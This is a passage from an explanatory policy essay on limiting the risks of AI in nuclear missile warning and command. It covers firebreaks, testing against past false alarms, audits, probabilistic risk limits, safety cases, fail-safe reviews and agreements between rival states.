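This restriction would delay the bombers. On 3 June 1980, waiting for NORAD to check its sensors would have taken about a minute. In a real submarine attack, a one-minute delay could prevent some bombers from escaping, but it would not affect US submarines.

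Kimball proposes further barriers, which he calls "firebreaks". Warning software would have no physical connection to launch authority, and planners would not use AI to pick targets for nuclear war plans or to revise targets once nuclear war had begun. An inspector can confirm that two systems are not connected far more easily than they can check how a large model behaves. Giving up AI targeting might reduce military efficiency somewhat, particularly in a long nuclear exchange, but a country can retaliate without AI targeting.

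### Tests, audits and training

Developers can test a program by replaying known false alarms, including the moonrise over Greenland, the falling rocket body, the sunlit clouds of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket. A program trained on these cases will pass, so testers need to keep some of them out of its training data. They could also remove every example of reflected sunlight from that data, then test the program on the 1983 clouds. It should report high uncertainty, because it was not trained on anything similar.

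Testers could also check Lin's claim that AI cannot fix the "test tape" problem of 1979. They would run an AI program through that year's false alarm twice, once with only NORAD's processed picture and once with the direct satellite and radar feeds. If the program still reported an attack the second time, it would have done worse than the officers on duty in 1979.

Tests with deceptive inputs need a team that plays the enemy. The team should try both to fake an attack and to disguise a real one, because a program that resists one trick may have become more vulnerable to the other. The Senate committee's bill would require the Pentagon's operational test office to evaluate autonomous and AI systems "against adaptive adversaries". But the Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The previous year's defence act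 already requires a standard framework for assessing the military's AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

Testing helps only if someone has to act on the results. Tests before the Iraq war had shown the Patriot missile system misclassifying aircraft, and the Army deployed it anyway. The buyer of a warning program could decide which failures would block deployment before the tests begin, when there is less pressure to excuse them.

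Buyers will also keep rewarding speed and detection if those are the only figures they see. An auditor could require every detection rate to be reported with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls for independent audits and regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations. The Senate bill would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For missile warning, the most useful entries would show how far each alarm went, how long officers took to resolve it, and whether the officers or the software were right when they disagreed. Even a few years of such records would be valuable, because risk analysts still rely on NORAD's counts from before 1985.

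Crews may trust a program too readily because it has nearly always been right. To counter this in training, instructors can insert wrong advice into exercises without warning, so that operators see the program fail. The best evidence for this approach is the small student experiment in which people who had seen the AI make one mistake were much less likely to respond to its false warning with a nuclear strike. Patriot crews, by contrast, had never practised with false alarms.

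If all the surprises in training are false alarms, crews may learn to dismiss every alarm, which would weaken deterrence. Exercises therefore have to include correct warnings that look implausible. They also have to run on separate equipment, because realistic false data on a live display caused the alarm of November 1979.

### A numerical limit on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan want governments to judge the whole command system by its results. They suggest that nuclear-armed states agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Each state could use whatever mix of people, old software and AI it liked, as long as it stayed below the limit.

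Their model is the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators at first required particular safety features without working out how likely each accident was. A 1975 study began to estimate those probabilities, and by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. The commission illustrates this approach with a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, which lets the skydiver choose between a rip cord and an automatic device.

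For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan propose an event tree, which follows one initial error through each safeguard that might stop it. Their example starts with AI producing false threat data. The numbers here are invented:

1. The false data appear once a year.
2. Backup systems fail to correct them one time in 1,000.
3. Officers who should check the original sensor data fail to do so one time in 100.
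4. Leaders who receive the resulting strike recommendation launch one time in 100.

Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 10,000,000 per year, so this type of error alone would use up the entire allowance. If leaders launched one time in three, the calm-period figure from Barrett and colleagues' statistical rule, the risk would be 33 times the allowance.

The existing system might not meet the proposed limit either. If leaders might launch in calm periods, the same risk model's median estimate is 0.9% a year for the United States and Russia together, 90,000 times the limit. If they would launch only in a crisis, the bottom of the model's range is 0.001%, still 100 times the limit. These estimates are very uncertain, but a state could hardly claim to have shown that its risk was below the limit.

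Saltini and Pan admit that risk analysis handles human and organisational failures poorly, and that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a pledge of human control guarantees. But an official figure of 1 in 10,000,000 that nobody could check would create the same false sense of security that they criticise.

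Their broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear weapon use, is more practical because analysts only need to compare a command system with and without a new program.

### How much testing can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial. The chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were about 3/*n*, that chance would be about 5%, because *e*^(−3) is about 0.05. So after *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/*n*.

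| Failure-free trials | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

A country would need 30 million years without an accidental launch to show from experience alone that it meets the proposed limit. Running a new program silently alongside the old one is more realistic and a sensible precaution, but it reveals little about rare errors. If the program handled 1,000 ambiguous events a year and raised no false alarms in three years, its operators could conclude only that it produces fewer than about one false alarm a year.

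With 1,000 events a year, the limit corresponds to one accidental launch in 10 billion events, so a test would need 30 billion events. A computer that simulated 1,000 events a second would finish in just under a year. But the simulation would have to include a model of the president, and the bound applies only if the trials are a fair sample of what the system will face. Thirty billion variations on the dangers that a programmer thought of would not test the system against one that the programmer missed.

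Testing each safeguard separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together. If three safeguards each pass 3,000 trials, the upper bound on each one's failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the three bounds gives 1 in a billion after only 9,000 trials, whereas showing that directly would take 3 billion. But the multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If one cause defeats all three once in 100,000 times, the real risk is 10,000 times the calculated one, and 3,000 trials have only about a 3% chance of including that cause.

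A structured safety argument, which engineers call a *safety case*, deals with such assumptions openly. Its writers state a claim, break it into smaller claims, and attach the evidence for each one. Independent reviewers then look for gaps. For a warning program it might include these claims:

- **The program cannot send a launch order.** Inspectors examine the physical connections.
- **Officers can do their job without it.** Crews switch it off during exercises and carry on.
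- **Officers reject most of its mistakes.** Exercises with wrong advice measure the rate.
- **These protections also hold in a crisis.** Reviewers check which rules a commander may waive.

The first two claims replace a tiny probability with something people can inspect. The last two remain difficult, but a safety case would at least identify them as the weak points. A safety case for Patriot would have shown that no evidence supported the belief that operators would compensate for misclassified aircraft. But the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so its value depends on reviewers with the time and authority to reject it.

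### Deciding where AI belongs

Lin offers a simpler method for sorting uses of AI before anyone estimates a probability. It is part of a set of five principles in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*:

1. People remain the most important part of nuclear command.
2. Nobody can judge the risk of AI apart from a country's forces, doctrine and command arrangements.
3. States are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements limiting AI in nuclear forces, because they could not verify them.
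4. Each state can reduce the risks from its own AI by restraint.
5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for example by confirming the identity of people who handle nuclear weapons.

For the fourth principle, Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky: mistakes do little harm, businesses already do something similar, people have time to review the output, they can compare it with the truth, the rest of the system works without the AI, and something can limit the damage if it fails. Lin also gives a tentative count of how many of these conditions each function of nuclear command meets.

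| Function | Conditions met, out of six |
|---|---|
| Managing the forces, including maintenance | 6 |
| Planning | 5 |
| Monitoring the situation | About 4 |
| Directing the forces | 2 |
| Decision-making | 1 |

The score for monitoring seems too generous for missile warning. Lin counts monitoring as allowing enough time for review, which is true of watching an adversary's exercises over several weeks. Officers assessing an apparent missile attack have only minutes, and they have no record of real attacks to compare with the output. On those two conditions, attack warning looks much more like decision-making. Lin does say the checklist should start a discussion and not end it.

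*Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, is less cautious about decision support. It classes AI for decision support and communications as relatively low risk, though in need of more research. It rejects automated retaliation and favours a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology is better understood and proven. Both assessments could be right about different programs, because "decision support" covers everything from maintenance forecasts to strike recommendations. This is a good reason to judge each use separately.

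The Senate committee's bill partly conflicts with the second principle. It would ban AI from launch decisions, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026), it also reinforces a ban on lowering the alert level of land-based missiles. Lowering the alert level is one way to give people more time to catch a program's mistakes.

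Someone also has to notice when AI is added to the system. Lin expects that managers of individual programmes will introduce it more often than senior policymakers will. A series of small upgrades, each reasonable by itself, could then remove a safeguard without anyone deciding to.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how nuclear systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment mostly behaves as designed, that human judgement is central and that testers can validate new technology, but AI weakens all three assumptions. Reviewers would also have to examine the intelligence and cyber tools outside nuclear command that shape what leaders believe.

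The response to the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 is evidence that outside scrutiny can work. Investigations by Congress and the General Accounting Office (GAO) exposed faults and poor record-keeping, and NORAD changed its equipment and procedures. However, the GAO was still finding false events in NORAD's computers in 1985, so one review is not enough. A government can conduct these reviews in secret and without a rival's cooperation, and they have almost no effect on deterrence unless they uncover a weakness and the news leaks.

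### Agreements between rivals

Some errors are easier to prevent with the other side's help, and launch notification is the clearest example. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. The weakness is that a notice may not reach the radar crew, as happened with the Norwegian rocket in 1995. To make this less likely, governments could send notices in a standard digital format directly to warning centres' software.

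An attacker might try to disguise a real launch as an announced test, but the notice gives a place and time, so a missile that left the announced path would stand out, and one announced test could not cover a large attack. Notices therefore weaken deterrence only slightly. Lack of political support is the greater problem. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 barred the United States from sending notifications and data under New START, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY25 NDAA Final Summary* (2024), and the treaty has since expired. The Senate committee has, though, asked the Pentagon to report on its efforts to reduce nuclear risks with Russia and China.

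Crisis hotlines address the next stage, when one side's response to a false alarm frightens the other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first in 1963. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects and the detection could create a risk of nuclear war. A government can use a hotline to explain why its bombers have just started their engines, but its word can hardly settle whether an attack is under way, because an attacker would also deny it. Hotlines therefore help most with accidents that both sides can already see.

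Horowitz has proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The naval agreement set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other and gave the two navies a regular way to discuss violations. A version for autonomous systems could set rules for how uncrewed craft should behave near another country's forces and how a government should report that one of its craft had acted without orders.

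Lin describes the kind of incident that such a safeguard might cover. American Aegis ships carry a type of interceptor that destroyed a satellite in 2008 after its software was modified, and the manufacturer is adding AI to Aegis. If a Chinese warning satellite detected one of these interceptors, its operators might conclude that the United States was attacking satellites. Lin notes that no government has pledged to keep a human in the loop for anti-satellite weapons.

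Under such an agreement, a state could pretend that a deliberate attack was a machine's mistake. Sharing records of the machine's commands might make the excuse harder to use, though the state could forge the records. The agreement would be more useful for minor encounters, where both sides want an explanation they can accept, than for the destruction of a warning satellite.

### Secrecy, verification and speed

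Militaries can object that published error rates would help an enemy. If an attacker knew which events a program dismissed, it could make a launch resemble them. This is a strong argument against publishing test cases or thresholds, but a much weaker one against audits. Auditors with security clearances can see the details, while the public gets yearly totals like those NORAD released until the mid-1980s. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's paper similarly recommends that governments publish research on fail-safe methods unless doing so would endanger national security.

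Verification is a harder problem. Satellites can count missile silos, but an inspector cannot tell what a computer does without examining its code, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* explains that a determined state could easily disguise the code's purpose. Lin adds that Russian and Western experts disagree on what counts as AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may be unable to verify human control of one another's weapons.

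Most of the safeguards described here do not need verification, because they protect the country that adopts them. Whatever Russia does, the United States is less likely to launch by mistake if it keeps its radar and satellite channels separate, and its rivals benefit too. Verification matters more for restraints that a state would like to escape, such as a promise not to use AI to hunt submarines.

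States could also limit activities that they can observe in one another. Lin suggests bans on anti-satellite weapons, weapons that strike the ground from space, and submarine-launched missiles that fly a low, fast path to shorten their flight. Other countries' sensors can observe tests of at least some of these. Longer flight times and safer satellites would give leaders more time to decide, and so less reason to depend on AI. But a ban on testing would not remove a weapon that a country had already developed.

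Finally, safeguards take time, which is a problem especially when a check uses up minutes without helping to resolve the alarm. In Barrett and colleagues' model of an apparent submarine attack, American leaders have 3.25 minutes. If a new procedure took two of those minutes and contributed no evidence, the share of alarms that stay unresolved would rise from 40% to 70%. Checks therefore have to run while officers are setting up the call, and planners should drop any that would not change a decision.

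How much deterrence a country loses by responding more slowly depends on which of its forces would survive the delay. A country that relies on exposed land-based missiles loses more than one with submarines at sea, and it may be more tempted to use software to speed up its response. For such a country, making missiles and communications harder to destroy may be a more acceptable safeguard than any rule about AI.
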